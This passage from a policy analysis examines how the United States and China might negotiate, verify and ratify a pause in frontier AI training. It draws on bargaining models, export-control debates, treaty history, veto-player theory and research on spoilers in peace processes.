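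A rough calculation suggests that many ways of dividing strategic control would leave both countries better off pausing than racing. In Gan's model, described earlier, each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. Suppose both governments expect the United States to end up with 70% of strategic control after a race. Leaving out the costs of development and of pausing, the race is then worth 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.7), or 2.28, to the United States. A pause that gives it a share *x* of control is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4*x*), so it should accept any share above 38%. China expects 30% from a race and should accept any share above 12%. These minimums add up to about 50%, which leaves the other half of control to bargain over.

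| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Share the US expects from a race | Share China expects from a race | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 30% | 38% | 12% | Yes |
| 40% | 80% | 20% | 45% | 5% | Yes |
| 15% | 70% | 30% | 65% | 27% | Barely |
| 15% | 70% | 40% | 65% | 36% | No |

In the last row, the shares of control that the two governments expect add up to 110%, so at least one government is too optimistic. They could disagree that much and still find terms if the risk were 40%, but not if it were 15%. These numbers are invented, and negotiators can't divide strategic control by the percentage point. But the calculation suggests that agreeing on how dangerous a race is may matter more than agreeing on who is ahead. The dialogue could help the two sides agree on the danger if they actually share their testing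 methods.

### What each side could offer

The United States could offer to slow down, and it could also offer chips, which Chinese companies want. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. A Tencent executive called the chip shortage the most severe problem in 2025.

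China could offer matching limits and access for inspectors. It could also act against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In September three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said the technique is common among AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reports. Beijing would find a ban on distillation easier to accept if it applied to every country's developers.

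If the United States sold China chips in exchange for a training limit, China could use them to break the limit. At the speeds used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days. Renting out computing power would be safer, because the owner can see who is using the chips and cut off access at once. However, US policy is moving the other way. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department put new limits on the remote use of some advanced chips and servers. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times.

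Beijing might not want rented computing power, because Washington could switch it off. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, a US research organisation, told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other cannot gain a technological "chokepoint" over it. Chips installed in China under joint inspection would give Beijing more security and Washington less.

Little of this bargaining has begun. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that big disputes over AI chips and export controls remain. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. In *Unpacking President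 Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), written after the leaders' first meeting of the year in May, CSIS judged that Beijing wanted to forestall new export controls and buy time. If so, Beijing may value the talks as much for the delay as for any agreement.

### Asking for a pause while tightening controls

Amodei wants China to join a coordinated slowdown but also wants to keep it behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. In November he again proposed coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

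Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that a Chinese lead would help the Communist Party automate repression and strengthen its armed forces. Anthropic estimates that tighter controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper also argues that if the two countries were level, companies would feel more pressure to skip safety checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic therefore expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead.

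A longer lead would also let the United States slow down safely for longer. If both countries had been advancing at the same rate and the United States halved its speed while China did not, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a 24-month lead would last four years. Controls also complement inspections by limiting what a cheater could do, since a country with fewer chips needs longer to complete a secret training run.

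But a longer lead does not by itself make a deal more likely. In the calculation above, raising the American share from 70% to 80% improves the terms Washington can demand but leaves the room for agreement the same size. A deal depends on whether the pause gives China more than a race would, and controls that continue throughout the pause make that less likely. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the agreement collapsed after two years under these controls, China would return to the race much further behind than when it signed.

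Lee objected by asking: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Anthropic did not answer this question in its May recommendations, which were to close loopholes in the controls, restrict access to American models, and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures would give China anything for complying.

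Export controls also make chips harder to count. Anthropic describes a prosecution over $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Inspectors would most need to find the smuggled chips, but declaring them would expose the companies that bought them. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a deadline, which Washington might see as a reward for smuggling.

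The controls may not deliver the lead that Anthropic expects, either. American Action Forum, a US think tank, notes that enforcers cannot track chips at scale, that allies have usually had looser rules, and that buyers can use subsidiaries to hide their identity. It cites DeepSeek as a sign that developers can adapt to a shortage of chips. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, so the country with more chips should also make more discoveries. That is plausible if the gap in computing power is large, but those discoveries do not help preserve a US lead if Chinese developers can copy them.

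Timing is a more serious problem for Amodei's plan. Anthropic described the 12-to-24-month lead as a possibility for 2028, but in September 2026 Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be only 6 to 12 months away. If he is right about the danger, the United States would have to negotiate long before it had the lead that is supposed to make negotiation productive.

Washington could ease the tension by saying what would end the controls. Under the nuclear deal with Iran, other governments lifted sanctions once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps, but kept the power to restore the sanctions. The United States could likewise allow a specified number of chips into inspected Chinese data centres after each period of verified compliance. The prospect of looser controls would give China a reason to sign, and the United States could tighten them again if China cheated. But if Washington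 means to keep China behind regardless of what China does, Beijing has no reason to accept limits in the hope of relief.

### Three routes to an agreement

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing ways to verify compliance, and introducing commitments step by step. This approach assumes very little trust at the outset, because each step is supposed to create the trust for the next. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about trade to The Straits Times, saying the two governments could start with farm products and leave chips until later.

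The United States and the Soviet Union offer an encouraging precedent for the gradual route. They set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than seven weeks later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the hotline alone did not produce the treaty. The two countries had been negotiating about tests since 1958, and they avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. The gradual route also takes years, and it fails if in the meantime anyone builds what the treaty is meant to prevent. The MIRI team itself warns that the longer an agreement takes, the harder it will be to enforce, because algorithms and hardware will have improved.

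In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that gradual diplomacy can work at present. They argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to its developers' model weights and training processes. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse caused by AI or the loss of control over an AI system. So they recommend that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts with agreed red lines, give their safety institutes formal powers to act in a crisis, and build back-channels now.

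The best example offered for drafting agreements before a crisis is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents the year before. Governments turned to them after the explosion and had a binding convention on early notification ready to sign by September. But the result was modest, since the convention obliges states to report accidents and does not limit the reactors they may build. A crisis in AI might similarly produce a better channel for reporting incidents but no cap on training.

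The crisis route relies on shared alarm instead of trust, so it depends on the two governments understanding the event in the same way. If each blamed the other's system, the crisis could speed up the race. The event would also have to be bad enough to change minds, but not so bad that the governments could no longer function. The Hugging Face break-in was evidently not bad enough. In the months after it, companies paused some of their work and the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, but nobody adopted binding limits.

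A third possibility is for the United States to slow down first and offer mutual inspection. It might halve the pace of its largest training runs for three months, admit Chinese inspectors to its leading laboratories, and promise to continue if China did the same. This would resemble Osgood's method and use Choussat and Khoja's whole-lab inspection to check each step. Both countries could then slow down "without having to naively trust one another", a phrase Amodo uses about verification technology.

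Under the same assumptions as before, three months at half speed would shorten the United States' seven-month lead by about a month and a half. That is a tolerable loss for finding out whether Beijing will respond. The inspections could do more harm, because American laboratories have more secrets to lose, and Washington cannot take back what inspectors have learned. It could reduce that risk by slowing down first and opening its laboratories only when China opened its own. Chatham House's account of the Chinese position suggests that Beijing might refuse even then.

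This is the only one of the three routes that could plausibly limit training within the 6 to 12 months that worried Amodei, because it requires neither a finished treaty nor a disaster. It is also the furthest from Trump's stated views. The other two routes complement each other, because officials who meet regularly can draft an agreement that a crisis might suddenly make acceptable, and they would know whom to call when it came. The present dialogue would be more useful if it began with drafting this agreement, even if neither government meant to sign soon.

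### States outside the agreement

A pause between the United States and China would leave other countries free to train frontier models. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, researchers could move abroad, companies that ignored safety could undercut those that didn't, and members could secretly carry out forbidden work in an unmonitored country. Members might then leave the agreement to avoid being overtaken.

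The team proposes a coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips. If it included the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and their close partners, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make competitive chips, and the chips it already owned would gradually wear out. Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping forbidden research anywhere. A state that kept pursuing superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

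Whether this could work depends on how many chips are already outside the coalition. If outsiders held 1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips and pooled them, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. The coalition would therefore need to include every country with a large stock, especially those in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies already train models. If the agreement relied on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition could not keep outsiders under it, because 1,000 chips could reach that total in a month. Over the long term, better algorithms might offset outsiders' gradual loss of hardware, although the MIRI team thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage that way.

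The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments deal with states that seek forbidden technology, but these examples are not reassuring. North Korea left the NPT, endured severe sanctions and built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has lived with that failure, but the team believes that a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. On that view, a coalition has to stop outsiders, not merely punish them, which explains why the draft treaty allows force. But attacking a data centre in a country that has nuclear weapons could start the kind of war the agreement was meant to avoid.

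Inducements carry less risk. Members could share their monitored computing clusters with countries that joined, for uses such as medicine, while richer members paid for most of the monitoring. The NPT similarly promised help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The offer could be attractive, since Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries care more about access to computing power than about writing their own rules. The MIRI team would combine the offer with a ban on importing AI services from countries that stay outside. If the United States and China both enforced that ban, few companies could afford to lose both markets.

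The offer requires the founders to share computing power that they currently guard. Trump said after Shenzhen that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Such a ban would keep chips out of unmonitored countries but leave less to offer countries that joined. It would also rule out the plan in *AI 2040* to put American data centres in Mongolia.

Governments outside the two leading powers want some influence over the terms. The UK prime minister has called for a global pact, but Britain has limited means to bring one about. In March, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the British government had promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Britain and similar countries could help draft a text, test models and recruit other members. But a pact without the United States and China would leave nearly all frontier training untouched.

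## Ratification and veto players

Trump and Xi could agree on every term of a pause and still fail to bring it into force, because others in both countries would have to approve it or carry it out. The Senate may reject an agreement that a president has signed, or officials may obstruct inspections that their own central government has promised.

### Two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes a national leader as negotiating at two tables at once, an international one with foreign leaders and a domestic one with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. A concession that makes sense at one table may be ruinous at the other. Putnam therefore divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I the negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and at Level II each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it. In practice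 the levels overlap, since negotiators consult people at home in advance and drop terms they expect to be rejected.

Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse or implement an agreement, with or without a formal vote. If a government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. By the same reasoning, AI developers who refused to admit inspectors would be declining to ratify a pause. Ratification does not have to be democratic, and Japan's armed forces had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

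A negotiator's *win-set* contains the agreements their constituents would accept in a straight vote for or against. Constituents compare each proposal with having no agreement, rather than with the agreement they would like best. A senator who thinks an AI race is tolerable will therefore reject pauses that a more frightened senator would accept. Both countries have to approve the same text, so a deal must lie in both win-sets. If either country amends the text, the negotiation reopens.

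Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In *voluntary defection*, a government breaks a promise it could keep because it gains by doing so, as a cheater does in the prisoner's dilemma. In *involuntary defection*, a leader wants to keep the promise but cannot get it approved or carried out at home. Penalties deter involuntary defection much less well, because the leader did not choose to break the promise.

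Involuntary defection can prevent a pause as surely as cheating. In the earlier assurance game, Beijing pauses only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the United States will too. If Beijing is 90% sure that the American president sincerely wants a pause, but gives the Senate only a 70% chance of approving it, it puts the chance of an American pause at 63% and keeps racing. It would stop only if it put the chance of Senate approval at about 74% or higher. Beijing might also suspect that a president who blamed the Senate had changed his own mind.

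Divisions at home can also help countries reach an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for faster growth, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and used the foreign pressure to win the argument at home. A credible Chinese offer to slow down could similarly strengthen the American employees and officials who want the United States to do the same.

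### A deal on six to nine months

Suppose two countries negotiate the length of a pause. Country A's constituents would accept between 3 and 9 months, while country B's would accept between 6 and 18. Any length from 6 to 9 months would satisfy both.

If A also needs the consent of a senator who refuses any pause longer than 5 months, A's win-set shrinks to between 3 and 5 months. B will not accept a pause shorter than 6 months, so no deal is possible, even though everyone else in both countries would still accept one.

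A side payment can win over a senator who would otherwise block the agreement. Suppose he objects to a pause longer than five months because each extra month would cost his state $1 billion in delayed data-centre construction. Country A's president could offer the state $1 billion in other federal projects in return for the senator's support for a six-month pause, or $4 billion for a nine-month pause. The president will pay only if the agreement is worth that much to him. Country B could also contribute, for instance by buying more of the state's exports.

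| A's domestic situation | A would accept | B would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objecting senator | 3–9 months | 6–18 months | 6–9 months |
| Senator refuses more than 7 months | 3–7 months | 6–18 months | 6–7 months |
| Senator refuses more than 5 months | 3–5 months | 6–18 months | None |
| The same senator receives $1 billion for his state | 3–6 months | 6–18 months | 6 months |

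Putnam stresses that a side payment should go to people whose votes it can change. A trade concession that benefits the whole country may achieve less than a smaller one that wins over an undecided senator. When President Carter needed votes for the Panama Canal treaties, his staff offered wavering senators inducements such as public works.

A somewhat smaller win-set can strengthen a negotiator. Suppose A prefers a short pause, B prefers a long one, and they split the difference. With no objecting senator, they settle on 7.5 months. If a senator in A refuses more than 7 months, they settle on 6.5, so A's negotiator gains a month by truthfully pointing to a constraint at home. During the Panama talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

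This advantage gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. If A claims that its legislature will accept at most 7 months and B claims that its legislature requires at least 8, the talks may fail even though both would accept anything from 6 to 9. Such bluffs are hard to expose because negotiators are often badly informed about each other's domestic politics. Putnam reports that even the allied negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged it.

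### Why vetoes also protect an agreement

The political scientist George Tsebelis studies how hard it is to change a policy once it exists. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines veto players as the individuals or groups whose agreement is required to change the status quo. For an American statute, these are the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of both chambers can override the president. (Tsebelis also uses the word "winset", but for the policies that could replace the existing one.)

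His theory applies to a law that makes developers wait before they use a new model to help build its successor. Suppose no such law exists, and the president ideally wants a wait of 20 days, the House 60 and the Senate 90. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. The president will then accept anything under 40 days, since a longer wait would be further from 20 than zero is. The House and Senate would accept much longer waits, so the president sets the limit. Suppose all three agree to a law requiring 30 days.

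An election then brings in a president who wants no wait at all. The need for both chambers and the president to agree, which kept the law weak, now also keeps it in force. He cannot repeal it, because both chambers prefer 30 days to anything shorter, and they cannot lengthen the wait unless they have the votes to override his veto. If his predecessor had imposed the 30 days by executive order, he could cancel the order on his first day in office.

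The number of veto players matters less than how far apart their positions are. A fourth body that wanted a 50-day wait would change nothing, because its position lies between those of the others. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A fourth body that wanted 10 days would accept only waits under 20, so the 30-day law could not pass.

Removing a veto can change a great deal, as it did in the European Community. Until 1987, any member government could in effect block a law in the Community's Council of Ministers. The Single European Act then introduced decisions by qualified majority. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed, and the members completed the single market within five years.

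Vetoes protect a pause only if its opponents need everyone's consent to end it. A single refusal to extend would end a pause with an expiry date, such as Finke's five-year agreement. Vetoes also fail to protect a pause if one person can withdraw a country from the agreement, as American presidents have done with treaties. And vetoes can protect bad rules. If Congress wrote a compute cap into law as a fixed number, the same three players would have to agree to a new one every time better algorithms made it obsolete. Congress could avoid this by letting a technical body adjust the number, if it were willing to give up that control.

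### Treaties that the Senate stopped

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can block one. A treaty needs votes from both parties, because neither has held two thirds of the seats since the 1960s.

Senators can also state their limits before negotiators finish. On 25 July 1997, five months before governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution 95–0. Senators declared that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that limited developed countries' emissions unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, and President Clinton's negotiators accepted a protocol without those commitments. His administration signed it in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

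The senators demanded a form of reciprocity from other countries, most prominently China. A pause that bound Chinese developers from the same date as American ones would meet a similar demand. The senators' economic condition would be harder to satisfy, because a pause would impose visible costs on some of America's most valuable companies, while its main benefit, preventing a disaster, would be harder to see.

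The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Every Democrat who voted supported it, but only 7% of Republicans did. Bower (2008) writes that people considered this the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small explosions and that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them. The objection about detection would be stronger against a low cap on AI training, since a developer with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month. The Senate's rejection left the United States free to test but gave it no reason to, and the country kept to its voluntary halt on nuclear tests for more than two decades after the vote.

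### The price of a dove's treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that a more dovish president than Nixon could also have gone to China, but would have had to concede more to win support at home. They dispute the old saying that only Nixon could go, because nobody could accuse such a fierce anti-communist of being soft. They support their argument with a game-theoretic model and two pairs of historical cases.

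In the model, each politician *i* judges the country's military effort by

*U* = (1 − *m*) + *g* · *m*/(*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of national resources spent on the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g*, which is higher for hawks, is how much the politician values strength against the rival. The first term is what remains for everything else, and the second is what the country gains from its relative strength.

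Suppose both countries spend 25%, and a treaty would cut both to 15%. A senator has a *g* of 1, and a dovish president has a *g* of 0.64.

| Outcome | Value to the senator | Value to the president |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| Both countries cut | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Only the United States cuts | 1.23 | 1.09 |

Suppose a senator wants a treaty only if the rival will comply, while the president wants it even if the rival cheats, because he would like to spend less anyway. The senator then can't infer from the president's signature whether the rival can be trusted. A hawkish president would sign only if he expected the rival to comply, so his signature would reassure the senator.

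A dovish president can make a treaty more credible to the Senate by winning the support of a hawkish senator who knows the subject. Other senators can learn from that endorsement even if they know the president bought it. The hawkish senator would demand more to endorse a treaty that the rival country was going to break, so a modest payment suggests that the treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues call this payment a ratification premium. It usually takes the form of military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

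President Carter offered almost enough to win Senate approval of SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic nuclear weapons that he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. He needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator whose judgement on defence many colleagues followed. Nunn asked for the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% in real terms, against the 3% that Carter had requested. Carter resisted, then announced about 4% on 12 December. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on the vote. Kreps and colleagues cite Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the debate and judged that the Senate would have approved the treaty in the second half of August, so the four months of bargaining may have prevented its ratification.

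President Obama made enough concessions to get New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia, through the Senate. When he submitted it, he promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons. After Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, he raised this to $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator he had courted most, still withdrew his support. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty, and it passed by 71 votes to 26 in December. In 2002 President George W. Bush had signed a similar treaty with much weaker inspection provisions, and the Senate approved it with no votes against.

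The comparison is suggestive, but two pairs of treaties cannot show how large the premium usually is. Relations with Russia had worsened by 2010, and some Republicans may simply have wanted to deny Obama a victory. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that such partisanship is hard to tell apart from sincere hawkishness. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) offers better evidence that the public responds differently to hawks. Its survey experiments found that hawkish leaders were better placed at home to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. But *Reacting to the Olive Branch* (Mattes and Weeks 2022) argues that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may face difficulties abroad that offset this advantage.

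This research suggests that Trump, who talks of winning at AI, could get a pause approved with fewer concessions than a president known for worrying about AI. Kreps and colleagues also note that few interest groups get involved in arms control, whereas trade agreements attract many, and each may want a concession of its own. In this respect a pause would be more like a trade agreement than a missile treaty, because AI developers, chip makers, utilities and investors would all have money at stake.

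The concessions presidents usually offer for Senate votes could also do harm. Carter and Obama won support by backing weapons outside their treaties. A president who won votes for a pause by exempting military training runs or speeding up data centre construction would give away part of what the pause was meant to limit. Funding for monitoring, chip security or defence against cyberattacks would be safer, and senators could still present it as a gain for national security.

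### American consent by three routes

The number of people who can block a pause in the United States depends on its legal form. A president can make an international agreement as a treaty or an executive agreement, and Congress can limit training by statute without an international agreement.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Provide money or, in general, create criminal penalties |
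| Executive agreement approved by Congress | The president and majorities in both chambers | Little, if Congress passes the domestic rules with it |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Give him powers over private companies that he does not already have |
| Statute | The president and majorities in both chambers, or two thirds of both without him | Bind China |

A treaty faces the highest barrier in the Senate and would probably need the House as well, because inspections need funding and penalties for private developers would require a statute. An executive agreement that Congress approves formally needs only simple majorities, though opponents in the Senate can usually force a vote to end debate, which takes 60 votes. Nixon used this route in 1972 for SALT I's Interim Agreement, a five-year limit on new missile launchers. The Senate approved it 88 to 2 and the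 House 329 to 7.

Congress could act in advance to make a pause easier to ratify. In the 1960s, it refused to carry out part of a trade deal that American negotiators had already accepted. To reassure trading partners, Congress passed a law in 1974 guaranteeing that it would vote on future trade agreements as a whole, without amendments. With a similar law for AI, China would know that Congress could reject a pause but not rewrite it.

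A president acting alone could stop federal agencies from training frontier models, change how the government issues export licences and admit inspectors to government sites. The president may need authority from Congress to order private developers to stop. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without such authority, even during the Korean War. A president might claim that authority under existing emergency laws, but developers could challenge the claim in court. A 1961 arms control law requires the Senate or Congress to approve agreements that would limit US armaments in a militarily significant way, though nobody has tested whether it covers AI models.

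A president without legal power over the developers would need each of them to cooperate. Any leading developer could ruin the pause by refusing, so the route with the fewest formal vetoes may give companies the most power. The armed forces would also have an informal say if a pause covered military systems. Kreps and colleagues find that presidents generally need the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, for an arms treaty, though that support is not always enough.

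A statute could make the pause reciprocal by authorising limits that take effect only when the president certifies that China has adopted matching ones, and that lapse if he withdraws the certification. It would bind companies, unlike an agreement made by the president alone, and it would depend on China's limits, unlike an ordinary statute. But it would let the president decide by himself when the pause starts and ends. Congress could require him to publish the inspectors' findings, or give itself a vote before the limits lapse.

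### Consent in China

In China, the State Council (the cabinet) concludes treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (the legislature) decides whether to ratify the important ones. A less formal agreement may need only the State Council's approval. But real authority lies with the Communist Party's leadership under Xi Jinping, who also heads the commission that commands the armed forces. If he wanted a pause, the legislature would be very unlikely to stop it.

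| Body | Likely role in a pause | Evidence about its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Decides whether to sign and on what terms | Strong that it decides, thin on what it would accept |
| National People's Congress | Ratifies important treaties | Strong that it follows the leadership |
| Ministries and regulators | Draft the terms and supervise developers | Moderate on their duties, thin on their disagreements |
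| Armed forces and security services | Advise on military uses and foreign inspectors | Thin |
| Local governments | Supervise local companies and data centres | Moderate from other policies, thin for frontier AI |

Several ministries would share the work, and their interests probably differ. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on global AI governance, the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, and other ministries promote industry and science. A ministry responsible for growth has more reason to resist a cap than one responsible for public order. Outsiders rarely see such disputes, and a public statement may show only the position that won.

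China's armed forces and security services are the least understood actors. They have reason to oppose foreign inspectors, who might learn about military projects or recruit informants. The security services may be one source of the resistance to outside access that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, but no public evidence shows whether they could overrule civilian officials or whether Xi would need to offer them anything in return for accepting inspectors.

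Concentrated power has mixed effects on bargaining. Xi can probably commit his government faster than an American president can, but Putnam points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure prevents a concession. American negotiators can point to the 34 senators needed to block a treaty, and Chinese negotiators have no equivalent. Hawks may also lose their advantage in making peace. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that autocrats who face little electoral pressure have less need to prove their toughness at home, so their desire to cooperate matters more. He therefore expects doves to be more successful peacemakers in autocracies. If he is right, a pause depends less on how Xi would defend it to the Chinese public than on whether Xi himself fears the race.

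Beijing may sign an agreement that local governments do not carry out. Local officials have long had strong incentives to deliver growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries, and Beijing sent its own inspection teams rather than rely on their reports. It could do the same for data centres. Frontier developers are few and prominent, which should make them easier to supervise than thousands of factories. Small training runs are harder to supervise, since officials in one city could shelter a site with 1,000 chips without the central government knowing. American inspectors who found the site would have to judge whether Beijing had cheated or had failed to control its own officials.

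## Spoilers: who they are and how they work

Someone with no vote on a pause could still wreck it, for instance by financing a forbidden training run and letting the other country find out. Political scientists call such an actor a spoiler. They developed the idea to explain why civil wars restart after a peace agreement, so it needs adapting to fit companies and government agencies.

### Stedman's three types

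The American political scientist Stephen Stedman introduced the concept of spoilers in 1997. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000) describes them as leaders or factions that see a coming peace as a danger to their power, interests or beliefs, and use violence to stop it. By his definition, spoilers exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact, because until then there is no peace to spoil.

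Inside spoilers sign the agreement and then fail to carry out their main obligations. They usually work by stealth, since they want the process to continue as long as it strengthens them. Outside spoilers never join or are excluded by the other parties, and they tend to attack openly.

Stedman also sorts spoilers by their goals and recommends a remedy for each type. He addresses these remedies to custodians, the outside governments and organisations that oversee a peace agreement.

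| Type | What it wants | Remedy | Danger of the wrong remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Something specific, such as security for its followers | Inducement: meet the demand if the other parties can accept it | Threats may provoke more violence |
| Greedy | As much as it can get at a tolerable cost and risk | Socialisation: set norms, then reward and punish conduct over a long period | Concessions alone encourage it to ask for more |
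| Total | Exclusive power, whatever the cost | Coercion: defeat it or go ahead without it | Concessions strengthen it |

Few custodians are willing to defeat a total spoiler by force. Stedman's alternative is the "departing train", in which the custodian announces that the process will go ahead with or without the spoiler and protects the parties that have joined. He warns that custodians often choose inducement because it is convenient, without asking whether the spoiler's demands are limited.

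A remedy for one spoiler can encourage another. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers unless the president carried out the agreement he had signed. The threat pressured him but emboldened extremists who wanted the peacekeepers gone. Stedman calls his findings provisional and tests them on only five cases, all from the 1990s.

### Character or opportunity

Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major objected in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007) that opportunity explains spoiling better than type does. In their view, a party with extreme aims will keep an agreement it has no means of overturning, while a party with modest aims may break one if it has little to lose and is likely to gain. It is also easy to call a party "total" after it has wrecked an agreement, but the label then explains nothing. Stedman says he judged each party's type by evidence of its intentions at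 the time.

A simple inequality shows where the two theories differ. An actor tries to wreck an agreement when

*qG* > *c*

Here *q* is the spoiler's chance of success, *G* is what it would gain and *c* is what it would lose by making the attempt. Meeting a limited spoiler's demand reduces *G* to almost nothing. For a total spoiler, *G* is so large that no realistic loss outweighs it. Whether a spoiler between these extremes makes the attempt depends on *q* and *c*, which Greenhill and Major think decide most cases.

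Suppose a developer would gain $50 billion if a pause collapsed, and a campaign to cause the collapse would cost $2 billion. With a 10% chance of success, the campaign has an expected return of $5 billion, so the developer goes ahead. With a 3% chance, the expected return is $1.5 billion, so a developer of the same character does not run the campaign.

People designing a pause can rely more safely on a potential spoiler's opportunity than on its type. Officials can count a company's chips and estimate what it would gain by cheating, but they can only guess what its executives want. Type still matters in choosing concessions, because better inspections may satisfy a company that fears being overtaken but will not satisfy one that wants the market to itself.

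### How extremists discredit moderates

A spoiler does not have to be strong enough to defeat anyone. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) models negotiations between the moderates of two sides, neither of which is sure that the other will honour a deal. When extremists on one side attack, the other side has to judge whether the first side's moderates could not stop the attack or did not try.

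Kydd and Walter find that extremists are most likely to succeed when the targeted side thinks the opposing moderates are strong, because it then expects them to control their extremists. If it thinks the moderates are weak, it learns little about their intentions from an attack.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that before an attack, the targeted side thinks the moderates are 75% likely to be sincere. Insincere moderates would let an attack through 80% of the time. Sincere moderates would fail to stop it 20% of the time if they are strong and 70% of the time if they are weak. After an attack, the chance that strong moderates are sincere falls to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.20), or 43%. For weak moderates it falls only to 0.525/(0.525 + 0.20), or 72%. In the assurance game with a threshold of two thirds, the targeted side would give up on the strong moderates and keep cooperating with the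 weak ones.

American officials probably regard Xi Jinping as firmly in control, so a secret training run by a Chinese company would look like Beijing's policy even if local officials had hidden it from Beijing. Beijing could more easily believe that an American company had defied a president with limited legal power over it. A government with a reputation for control would therefore have to expose and punish its own violators quickly, preferably before foreign inspectors found them.

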